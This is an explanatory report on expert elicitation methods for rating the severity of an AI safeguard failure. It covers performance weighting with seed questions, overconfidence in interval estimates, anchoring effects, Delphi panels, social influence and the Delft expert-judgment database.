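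It is better to ask for the added damage in dollars and work out the bands afterwards. If "high" starts at $1 million, C might give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of $1,000, $100,000 and $18 million. Because these span more than four powers of ten, analysts would spread C's probability evenly between percentiles on a log scale. On that scale, $1 million lies 44% of the way from C's median to C's 95th percentile. The chance of exceeding it is therefore 5% plus 56% of the 45% between those two percentiles, or 30%, the same as in the table. With this procedure, C answers in the same format as the seed questions and does not decide what counts as "high".

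### What ten seed questions can tell apart

Ten questions are enough to show that B's ranges were too narrow, but not that A is better than C, even though A's weight is three times C's.

Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions and differed only in four medians. One expert's medians on those four equaled the true answers. By convention, a true answer equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so this expert's hits were (1, 6, 2, 1) and the calibration score was 0.39. The other expert's medians were less accurate, but the hits were (1, 4, 4, 1) and the score was 0.83. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated. They would use the score to separate experts above a threshold such as 0.05 from those below it, not to rank those above it. However, the weights are proportional to the scores, so differences above the threshold still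 affect how much each expert counts.

Small changes in the seed results can also change the filter rating. In each row below, one or two true answers fall just on the other side of a percentile, and everything else stays the same.

| Seed results | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | High or severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As scored | 0.76 | 0 | 0.24 | 19% |
| One more answer falls below A's 5th percentile | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 | 22% |
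| One fewer answer falls above C's 95th percentile | 0.46 | 0 | 0.54 | 23% |
| B has one fewer miss at each end | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 32% |

A single answer can put C ahead of A, but this has little effect on the rating because A and C roughly agree about the filter. Two answers can bring B back with about a fifth of the weight, which raises the result to 32% because B's view of the filter is so different.

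The cutoff also lets many overconfident experts through. The table below shows how often three kinds of expert would score below 0.05. The 30-question column and the ten-question figure for a well-calibrated expert come from Calleo's simulations. The other two figures come from adding up the probabilities of all the hit patterns that ten questions can produce.

| Expert | Below 0.05 with 10 questions | Below 0.05 with 30 questions |
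|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 3% | 4% |
| Ranges 65% of the correct width, containing the truth 71% of the time | 27% | 65% |
| Ranges half the correct width, containing the truth 59% of the time | 56% | 96% |

So a panel with ten seed questions will usually keep an expert whose "90%" ranges are really 71% ranges. Ten is nonetheless the median number of questions in the 45 published studies that Calleo re-analysed. In those studies, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05. Cooke originally advised eight to ten questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15, based on practical experience. They also show that the chi-square curve fits poorly with only ten questions, which they give as another reason not to take differences between calibration scores too seriously.

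More questions also make the test stricter. If C had answered 20 questions with the same shares of hits, the calibration score would have been 0.02 instead of 0.19, and C would have lost all weight. Scores based on different numbers of questions are therefore not comparable. When one member of the carp panel answered only 11 of the 15 seed questions, the analysts scored everyone as if they had answered 11, which raised the leading expert's score from 0.66 to 0.76.

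All these figures assume that the seed questions are independent, which may be hard to arrange for AI. Five questions about ransomware losses in five regions in the same year are close to being one question. If attacks surge worldwide, an expert who did not foresee the surge will miss on all five. In Calleo's simulations, well-calibrated experts with ten questions scored below 0.05 in 2.9% of cases when the questions were independent and in 14.3% when they strongly shared a common cause. With 100 questions that shared a cause this strongly, the figure rose to 68%. In three real panels that Calleo examined, on political violence, terrorism, and oil and growth, the 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates depended on how Calleo modelled the links between questions.

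One response is to treat the weights as uncertain. Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts' "Classical" Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, point out that a new set of similar seed questions would most likely give the same experts different weights. They pull each weight towards the panel's average, and pull the least certain weights hardest. This should help when there are few seed questions, but their test, on two studies with enough questions to check it, was inconclusive.

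How much performance weighting matters depends on whether experts' scores reflect lasting skill. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, call the opposite view the Random Expert Hypothesis: differences in performance come from temporary disturbances, not from anything persistent about the experts. If it were true, B's bad result would not help predict B's next answer, and equal weighting would be the sensible choice.

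### What a regulator could do with the two results

A regulator who has to decide whether to halt the service now has two figures, 45% and 19%. Whether it matters which one they use depends on how much worse it is to leave a serious failure running than to halt the service needlessly. At 45%, halting is the better choice if leaving a serious failure running is at least 1.2 times as bad as a needless halt. At 19%, it has to be about 4.4 times as bad. The choice between the weightings therefore matters only to regulators who put the ratio between 1.2 and 4.4. A regulator who puts it at ten would halt the service on either figure, and one who puts it at one would not halt it on either.

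Their case for 19% is that B's confidence has proved unreliable, whereas equal weighting takes it at face value. B's 60% on "severe" may reflect the same overconfidence as B's ranges, which missed the true value six times out of ten.

But B could still be right. The seed questions tested whether B's ranges were wide enough in general, while the rating depends on what B knows about this failure. B may have recognised in the logs the methods of a group that attacks power grids. A and C might not notice this, and no result on ransomware payments would show whether B is correct.

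Three true answers fell below B's ranges and three above, so B was overconfident but not biased towards high answers. If all six had fallen below, the regulator would have had reason to suspect B of overstating harm. The seed results therefore support moving B's 90% some way towards the middle, but not replacing it with A's 15%. The classical model cannot make that correction because it can only reduce B's weight.

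Defenders of the method deny that it throws experts away. Cooke writes that experts with zero weight are not rejected, because a smaller group already captures their input. Hanea and Nane add that every expert helps to set the full range for each question. In a study of melting ice sheets that they cite, removing an expert with zero weight would have cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. Neither reply helps much here. A and C do not capture B's input, since they put 2% and 5% on the band to which B gives 60%, and helping to set the range does little to make up for leaving out B's main conclusion.

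Before settling the rating, the regulator should ask B for reasons and check them against the logs where possible. If B names particular accounts, an investigator can look at them within a day or two. The regulator can rely on the lower figure with more confidence if B offers nothing specific.

The regulator should also see the seed results, each expert's own answer, and both pooled figures. If the developer reported only that a scored panel had put the chance of a serious failure at 19%, nobody outside would know that one of its three members had put it at 90%.

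## Experiments on overconfidence, anchoring and group discussion

Expert B's 90% ranges missed six true answers out of ten, which is a common result in psychology experiments. In the standard experiment, researchers ask people for a low and a high figure for a quantity such as a city's population, chosen so that they are 90% sure the true figure lies in between. Typically, only three to six ranges in ten contain the true figure.

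### Why ranges come out too narrow

*Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) examined why people's 90% ranges contain the truth less than 90% of the time. Inconsistency explains some of the shortfall. Someone who makes some ranges too wide and others too narrow loses more hits on the narrow ones than they gain on the wide ones, so they fall short of 90% even if their average width is right. But the main cause was that people's ranges were too narrow for what they knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. If beliefs are normally distributed, a 90% range that narrow contains the truth 49% of the time.

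Errors of this size matter when experts fill in the missing values of a risk model. Suppose an expert estimates that about 15 of the 600 flagged accounts in the nine-day filter case belonged to attackers, with a 90% range of 5 to 45 (a factor of three either way). If that range is only 40% as wide as it should be on a log scale, the correct range is about 1 to 230.

How overconfident people appear depends heavily on how the question is worded. Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers than when they gave ranges. A LessWrong post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern cites an experiment in which people's 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave the whole range at once, and 57% of the time when they answered separate questions about the low and high ends. Part of the apparent overconfidence therefore comes from the question,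 though 57% is still well short of 80%. So a severity panel could also ask how likely it is that the added damage exceeded $1 million, which is close to a two-answer question. If that probability does not fit an expert's range, the organisers should ask why.

*Overconfidence over the Lifespan* reports that experts make more accurate predictions than novices but also give narrower ranges, so they are often about as overconfident. Plenty of practice with quick, unambiguous feedback does improve calibration. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the early research in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1981) and found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated after several years of putting probabilities on their forecasts. Forecasters know by the next evening whether it rained, whereas people who rate safeguard failures may never learn how much harm a failure did.

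### Does the four-part question fix it?

The IDEA protocol asks experts how confident they are in their range instead of telling them how confident to be, because people hardly change the width of their ranges when experimenters ask for more or less confidence. People may also give a 90% range and then, when shown it and asked how likely it is to be right, answer 50% or lower.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared this four-part question with a three-part version that fixes the confidence level in advance. In three small studies, groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted numbers of marine invertebrates. On average, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time (95% confidence interval about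 60% to 77%). Two of the studies suggested that the four-part version was better by 0.61 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large.

The four-part question probably helps but does not widen ranges enough. Its 80% ranges missed nearly one time in three, when they should have missed one time in five. In the bell-shaped case, they were about 78% as wide as they should have been. An 80% range of 5 to 45 attackers would have to widen to roughly 4 to 62, a much smaller correction than the one above.

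Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and asked people for the probability of each. This worked better than asking for a 90% range, regardless of how finely they divided the scale, and people who had done it considered a broader range of values when they later went back to giving ordinary ranges. The method would suit a severity panel well. The organisers could list intervals of damage from nothing to more than $1 billion, and each expert would have to give a probability for the worst interval, even if that probability was zero.

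Jon Baron, in a reply that appears in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that stretching everyone's ranges by a fixed factor would work, although it would be simpler. He does not claim to know the research well, but his impression is that no mathematical fix works consistently, while some psychological ones might help a lot. The figures above fit that view, since a correction large enough for the worst laboratory results would make the ranges of Speirs-Bridge's experts about twice as wide as necessary.

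### Anchors that matter and anchors that don't

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65.

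*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. If that is the gap between people shown a high number and those shown a low one, the average person in the high group gives a higher answer than about four in five of the low group. The effect stays large after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results over dull ones. But results vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

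The type of anchor explains some of the variation. Random numbers like those on the wheel have less effect, and numbers that just happen to be nearby may have none. A large replication of an experiment with nearby numbers found an effect of 0.04. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for things, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

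A meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids this problem by varying the conditions within one preregistered project with 1,968 participants. Anchors had less effect when they carried less information about the answer and when participants received help in resisting them. Mental strain and extreme anchors made the effect larger. Incentives, which had seemed to reduce anchoring in the meta-analysis, made little or no difference. People who felt they knew more about the subject were less affected.

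These results suggest that panel members who start by reading the developer's incident memo risk anchoring on its damage figure. The figure concerns the same quantity they have to estimate, it comes from the people who know the system best, and the panel may be working under time pressure. Even an absurdly low figure might influence their estimates.

### Judges, dice and the developer's proposed band

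Criminal sentencing is the closest well-studied parallel to severity rating. A judge has to turn a case file into a number, with no right answer to check it against, after hearing numbers from parties who want a particular result. *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three experiments in which legal professionals sentenced a hypothetical offender after hearing a demand for a certain prison term. The demand came from an irrelevant source in one experiment, was known to be random in another, and was produced by the participants themselves throwing dice in the third. Their sentences moved towards the demand in all three. The effects were 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80 standard deviations, but the samples were small (42, 39 and 52 people) and all three confidence intervals came close to including zero.

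*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined these experiments with others, for a total of 93 results from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. About a quarter of the participants were legal professionals or law students. Some studies compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and others compared a high anchor with a low one. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

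| | Anchor or no anchor | High or low anchor |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant anchors | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Sum demanded by the plaintiff | 0.82 | 1.20 |

Professionals were a little less affected than laypeople in both types of study, but neither difference was statistically significant. The safest reading is that anchoring is somewhat weaker in experts who know their subject, but still present. Organisers cannot easily avoid the problem by choosing experts who are less prone to anchoring, because most tests of individual susceptibility are too unreliable.

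The last row of the table is the most relevant to a developer who proposes a severity band for its own failure. The plaintiff's demand moved awards more than most other anchors did, even though everyone in court knows that the plaintiff wants money. Some of the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues discuss also found that a higher demand raised the award without making the injury seem any worse. Similarly, a panel that has seen the developer's proposed band might agree with an outside investigator about what happened and still choose a lower severity rating.

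The parallel is imperfect because a developer, like a defendant, wants a low number, and defendants' counteroffers had a weak effect of 0.24, though that figure is based on only four results. But a defendant usually responds to a number that has already been given, while a developer's memo may well contain the first number the panel sees.

Suppose the experts' damage estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, which is modest given how little anyone knows about the filter gap. An anchor that lowers the estimates by 0.40 standard deviations then divides each one by 2.5. A panel that would have estimated $2 million now estimates $800,000, and the finding falls below a "high" band that starts at $1 million. Averaging the estimates does not remove this error, because the anchor shifts them all in the same direction.

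Having experts choose from a few fixed bands would not prevent anchoring. Bystranowski and colleagues found clear anchoring on scales with fixed limits as well as on open ones. Presenting a competing number was associated with weaker anchoring in studies with an unanchored comparison group, but not in studies that compared high and low anchors. Withholding potential anchors at first, as IDEA requires, is better protection, especially if the organisers also publish the first-round answers.

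If the organisers tell the panel that 5% of similar attacks succeed without help from an AI model, experts should move their estimates towards that baseline, because it is evidence. But if the baseline is out of date or describes a different type of attacker, the whole panel will be wrong in the same direction. Experts could estimate the baseline themselves before seeing it, and the organisers should say where it comes from and which attackers it covers.

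### Delphi against meetings and averages

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) counted the results of controlled comparisons. Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The paper found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

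Delphi's record of 12 wins to 2 against simple averages is fairly convincing. If every study were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 80 times. A split at least as lopsided as Delphi's 5 to 1 record against meetings would occur more than once in five times, so the evidence that Delphi beats a meeting is thin. These counts also do not show how large the wins were. Rowe and Wright add that laboratory versions of Delphi often differ from the original method, with little control over how much panel members know or what feedback they get, and that a better-run Delphi might do better. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, notes that there are few validation studies and that many leave out the relevant conditions.

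*Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2011) compared the four methods directly, with 227 people and 11 groups per method. Each group answered ten factual questions, giving each answer as a percentage. A nominal group works much like an IDEA panel, and members of a prediction market trade bets. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi beat meetings on two questions and matched them on eight, while markets did worse than meetings on three and better on none. Delphi was also more accurate than the average of its members' earlier answers, while nominal groups improved little on that average.

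This result is disappointing for anyone hoping that structure makes a large difference, but discussion could add little on this task because Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which group members did not hold different relevant information. On a severity panel, one expert may know how the filter routes requests and another how ransomware groups choose targets, so they can learn from each other. Participants preferred talking in person to communicating by computer, so a panel's satisfaction with its meeting is weak evidence of the quality of its rating.

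### When estimates converge

Delphi panels get feedback between rounds, and an experiment at ETH Zurich shows how such feedback can go wrong. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for answers within 40% of the truth. Between rounds, students saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing for the rest.

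Students who saw other people's answers gave answers that were closer together, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The group's answers also shifted so that the true value lay nearer the edge of their range, and sometimes outside it. These students became more confident than those who had not seen other people's answers.

The experiment also supports averaging answers on a log scale for quantities such as the number of attackers. The true number of murders was 198, but the ordinary average of the first answers was 838 because a few were enormous. The log-scale average was 174. Across all six questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than a student's own first answer in only 21.3% of cases, compared with 77.1% for the log-scale average. The students who saw only the group's ordinary average therefore had a very poor guide.

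Later researchers have drawn a more hopeful conclusion about social influence. It rests on an identity that Lorenz and colleagues themselves use, in which every error is a squared distance:

average error of the members = error of the group's average + spread of the members' answers

Suppose 20 of the flagged accounts belonged to attackers, and three experts estimate 10, 20 and 60, for an average of 30. After a discussion they estimate 25, 30 and 35, which also average 30. The panel's average is no more accurate than before, but its members' average squared error has fallen from 567 to 117. All three estimates are now above the true number, whereas only one was before.

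Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, checked this pattern in six published experiments. Some experiments included written or spoken discussion, and in others people saw only numbers. Answers moved closer together in 90% of 2,236 trials. Group members usually became more accurate, even in many cases where the group's average got worse.

This helps someone who wants advice from one panel member after the discussion. It helps a regulator much less, because the regulator uses the combined figure and may take a narrow spread as a sign of certainty. The 1964 RAND test supports this concern, since feedback brought the answers closer together without improving them. A regulator should therefore judge the panel's uncertainty partly by the first-round answers, which members give before they influence one another.

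Showing the panel everyone's answers, as IDEA does, seems at least as good as showing the average. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found similar gains in accuracy from both. In the Zurich experiment, the true value moved less towards the edge of the group's range of answers when students saw all the answers.

### The senior voice

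Whether discussion improves the combined figure depends largely on who influences whom. Pilgrim and Becker give a formula:

change in the group's average, in standard deviations = unevenness of influence × correlation between influence and estimate

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the members' influence divided by its mean. Suppose four experts think that 30 accounts belonged to attackers and a senior colleague thinks 10 did, so the average is 26. With equal influence, the average would stay at 26 after discussion. If the senior colleague has 60% of the influence and the others have 10% each, unevenness is 1 and the correlation is −1, so the average falls by one standard deviation, which is 8, to 18.

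A fall to 18 is an improvement if the senior colleague is right. Groups tend to become more accurate when their more accurate members have more influence, but those members can have too much influence, because even the best member may be less accurate than the average of everyone's estimates. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* summarises experiments in which influence made both individuals and the group's average more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts. Results were markedly different in networks with a few central people.

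Initial estimates also affect whether a dominant member helps the group. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that if influence is unrelated to accuracy, the benefit of having a dominant member depends on how likely a randomly chosen member is to move the group towards the correct answer. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 people and also found that the effect of concentrated influence depends on the initial estimates.

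When experts rate severe harms, most may give a low figure and one or two a very high one, which puts most of the panel below the average. Whoever comes to dominate the discussion will then probably pull the average down. This improves the rating if the high figure is a mistake, as it was with the starfish on the Great Barrier Reef, but makes it worse if the worried minority is right.

*Elaborating or Aggregating?* reports three experiments in which some groups had to reach consensus and others had a randomly chosen leader. The benefit of discussion over simple averaging differed strongly between the two kinds of group, and it also depended on how far members shared the same error. When they shared little error, discussion generally added little. A panel whose members have all read the same misleading memo might gain more from discussion, provided at least one of them has a reason to doubt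 the memo.

### Groupthink

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups come to value agreement over a realistic look at the alternatives when they are under pressure, cut off from outsiders and led by someone with a known preference. Many people would use "groupthink" more broadly, for all of the effects described above. Janis's evidence was a set of case studies, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Critics point out that he knew how each decision had turned out, which makes it easy to find symptoms of groupthink in the failures.

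Tests have supported parts of Janis's theory of groupthink. In a 1977 laboratory experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leader encouraged open discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than groups whose leader pushed a view of their own. The closeness of the group, which was central to Janis's theory, made no significant difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1992 when they had raters score historical accounts of government decisions. Faults in a group's structure and procedure predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but closeness and outside threats did not.

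For a severity panel, the theory is therefore useful mainly for its claims about leaders. The panel has little reason to avoid experts who know and like one another, but more reason to keep its chair from giving an opinion first. Anonymity does not fully prevent convergence, since the Zurich students converged without ever meeting.

### Rare, severe harms

Laboratory researchers need questions with known answers, and they usually choose ones their participants know something about. Lorenz and colleagues excluded questions their students would have known nothing about. They also paid only for accuracy, so nobody had a reason to mislead the others, whereas an expert employed by the developer might have one.

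The bigger gap in the evidence concerns the small chance of a very bad outcome. Experiments on 80% and 90% ranges measure how often the truth falls outside them, but not by how much, and a rating of "critical" may depend on how much. Suppose an expert's best estimate of the damage from the filter gap is $100,000, with a 5% chance that it exceeded $1 million. If the expert's beliefs are bell-shaped on a log scale, the implied chance of more than $10 million is about 1 in 2,000. Widening the range by as much as the results of Speirs-Bridge and colleagues imply raises that chance to about 1 in 200. Correcting for the worst ranges that Soll and Klayman found raises it to nearly 1 in 10. A regulator cannot learn from laboratory experiments which of these corrections to apply to a panel rating AI safeguard failures, or whether the bell shape holds for such extreme outcomes.

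Experience would only slowly reveal whether a panel is well calibrated. Suppose a panel gives each of 100 safeguard failures a 1% chance of causing a major loss, when the true chance is 3%. Even if someone traces every loss, there is about a one in five chance that they will find one or none, and the panel will look well calibrated.

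## How real panels scored on questions with known answers

Panels that a company or public agency has hired to advise on a real decision are a closer guide to how a severity panel would perform than laboratory experiments, where many participants answer questions unrelated to their work. For more than 90 such panels, analysts have compared the experts' answers to seed questions with the correct answers.

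### The Delft database

The largest collection comes from Delft University of Technology. Cooke and Goossens, in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, reviewed 45 panels conducted up to 2006. The panels' 521 experts gave about 67,000 probability distributions on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes, option prices and falls from ladders. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, added 33 panels from 2006 to early 2015. These were better funded and documented than the earliest panels. Cooke and colleagues later extended this newer series to 49 panels with 530 experts. None of the panels dealt with AI. The nearest subjects were information security, terrorism, political violence and the doses at which bioterror agents harm people.

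Most of the experts were poorly calibrated. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that 133 of the 516 experts in the newer panels (26%) had calibration scores that reached the usual cutoff of 0.05. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 95% would have reached it. Most panels had one or two experts who passed. A developer who recruits five respected specialists without testing their calibration can expect three or four of them to fall below the cutoff.

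Averaging the experts' probabilities corrects much of their individual error. In the 45 early panels, this equally weighted average scored 0.05 or less only seven times. IDEA's usual method of averaging the limits of the experts' ranges did much worse, scoring below 0.05 in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels.

Best estimates also improve when analysts combine experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians. A panel of 48 experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to the true number, 200. Across 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from an equally weighted distribution and 1.65 times the error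 from a performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty and combining their distributions. Weighting experts by performance added less, even though the analysts had set the weights using the same questions.

### Performance weighting on new questions

Analysts compare the two kinds of weighting by multiplying each combination's calibration score by its information score. On this measure, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of the 45 early panels and in 32 of the next 33. The exception among the 33 was a four-person panel on enrolling children in health insurance in Nebraska.

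These wins are weak evidence, because the analysts tested the weights on the same answers they had used to set them. Testing the weights on the panel's real questions would be better, but the true answers to those seldom become known. Analysts therefore split the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set. With ten seed questions, they can train on eight and test on the other two, repeating this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

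Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting still outperformed equal weighting in 26 of 33 panels when they used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times. In the larger set of 49 panels, performance weighting did better in 42. In the 33 panels, its score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting on the questions that had set the weights, but only 1.4 times on the test questions.

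The remaining advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges, and its calibration was worse. In the 49 panels, the average calibration score on test questions was 0.43 with performance weighting and 0.54 with equal weighting. As a rough illustration, if every test set had two questions and true answers were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, a score of 0.43 would correspond to 90% ranges that contain the truth about 74% of the time, and a score of 0.54 to ranges that contain it about 88% of the time.

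Cooke and colleagues call this penalty modest and think the gain in information justifies it, since doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. The trade-off is less attractive for severity ratings. A regulator might get a range that covers two severity bands instead of four, but the true severity would fall outside it about twice as often. If the main worry is missing a serious failure, the wider range is probably better.

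The information security panel, in which 13 experts answered ten seed questions, shows the same trade-off on a small scale. Performance weighting raised the information score from 1.0 to 1.7 but lowered the calibration score from 0.80 to 0.71, even on the questions used to set the weights.

How well the method works depends mostly on whether the panel has at least one very good expert. Performance weighting typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting on test questions when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high otherwise. The number of experts and the number of seed questions mattered less.

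Performance weighting that works on the original questions may not work on new ones. A panel on surgical procedures in San Diego did better with performance weighting on the full set of seed questions, but did worse with it on test questions at every training-set size. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes another failure, in a panel on repairing obstetric fistulas whose eight experts all performed poorly. With only one or two training questions, one of them could get lucky, receive most of the weight and then do badly on the rest.

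### Clemen's objection and the choice of split

The decision analyst Robert Clemen began the dispute over new questions. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), he asked whether the weights reward honesty on each question and how the method performs on questions that did not set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting won in nine of the 14 panels he tried, and chance alone would produce at least nine wins about one time in five. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen raised.

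Other researchers who used Clemen's test got mixed results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 panels, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ greatly from those in the original studies.

Cooke's main reply is that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who got it wrong, and the analyst then tests the combination on that question. In his coin example, one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined chance of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert has done better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the weight of the second. The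 combination then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst tests it on the removed tail. Likewise, when the analyst removes a head, the combination gives heads only a 32% chance. Over all ten tosses, the combination's likelihood score is nearly 90 times lower than with equal weights.

The example is correct, but its assumption of exactly five heads is a little convenient. In ten tosses of a fair coin, one side leads by at least two about three times in four. One expert then gets at least 16 times the weight of the other, and the combination predicts new tosses worse than equal weighting would. So some of what Cooke treats as a flaw in the test is a real instability in this kind of weighting.

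Cooke's advice on how to split the seed questions has also changed. In 2013 he recommended training on less than half of them and keeping at least eight for the test, so a panel with ten would train on at most two. In 2017, Colson and Cooke preferred to train on 80%. The table shows how their results for the 33 panels vary with the split.

| Share of questions used for training | Panels in which performance weighting won | Typical score relative to equal weighting | Probability of at least this many wins by chance |
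|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 | 24% |
| 40% | 20 | 1.26 | 15% |
| 60% | 24 | 1.31 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 | 0.2% |

Under the 2013 advice, these panels therefore provide little evidence that performance weighting is better, but under the 2017 advice they provide a lot. There is good reason for the later advice, because weights based on two questions are unstable and do not resemble the weights a real panel would use. But a test on two questions can hardly detect bad calibration, since a combination whose range misses one of the two true answers still gets a calibration score of 0.19.

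Performance weighting was ahead on average at every split. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, tried every split in 62 panels, most of them older. By Colson and Cooke's count, performance weighting won in 45. After removing overlapping and subdivided panels and adding their own 33, Colson and Cooke count 54 wins in 73 panels, which is hard to attribute to luck. This evidence is not fully independent, because Colson and Cooke used Eggstaff's computer code and Mazzuchi has also written papers with Cooke. Colson and Cooke find the disagreements between different researchers' programs disturbing.

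A panel's weights can depend heavily on which seed questions are used to set them. A 2018 panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for training. Across those 560 training sets, eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests validate performance weighting (PW) as a method, "but not a specific PW combination". A developer therefore cannot defend its own panel's rating by citing the method's 42 wins out of 49.

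### Is the gain worth the effort?

Hemming and colleagues tested performance weighting on the answers of 58 experts, in eight groups, to 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef. Only 23 of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05. Performance weighting hardly changed the groups' calibration but narrowed their ranges by about a tenth of the full range of answers. The researchers call the improvement modest and warn that it can't be guaranteed in advance. They used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

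Testing experts this way takes considerable effort. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions whose answers would arrive within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. Cooke and Goossens estimate that most of their panels took one to three person-months of work. They concede that leaving out the seed questions would save some of that work, but they do not think weighting experts equally without testing them is a convincing alternative.

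In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) also questioned whether weighting experts helps. In a reply with the same title, Cooke (2015) objected that they had not used the large public record of experts' performance in their evaluation.

The best argument for giving a severity panel seed questions may be that they let a regulator check whether the panel's combined answer is calibrated, however the analysts combined it. Cooke and Goossens themselves see no scientific objection to equal weighting if the client prefers it and the combined answer's calibration is acceptable. A developer could therefore score its panel, report the result and still give every expert the same weight.

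### From seed questions to the real question

All of this assumes that experts who do well on seed questions also do well on the question that matters. That requires differences between experts to persist from one question to the next, and there is strong evidence that they do. Cooke and colleagues tested the opposite view, the Random Expert Hypothesis, which holds that these differences are just noise. For each seed question, they randomly shuffled the panel's answers among imaginary experts, and they repeated this 1,000 times per panel. If the hypothesis were true, two or three of the 49 real panels would be expected to have an average calibration score above 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the hypothesis may still hold in about a fifth of the panels.

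But the shuffled answers all came from seed questions, usually in a single exercise. An expert who was tired throughout, or who happened to know the subject of most of the seed questions, would also look consistently different from the others. The same paper acknowledges that if such local causes explain the differences, the results might not extend to the real questions.

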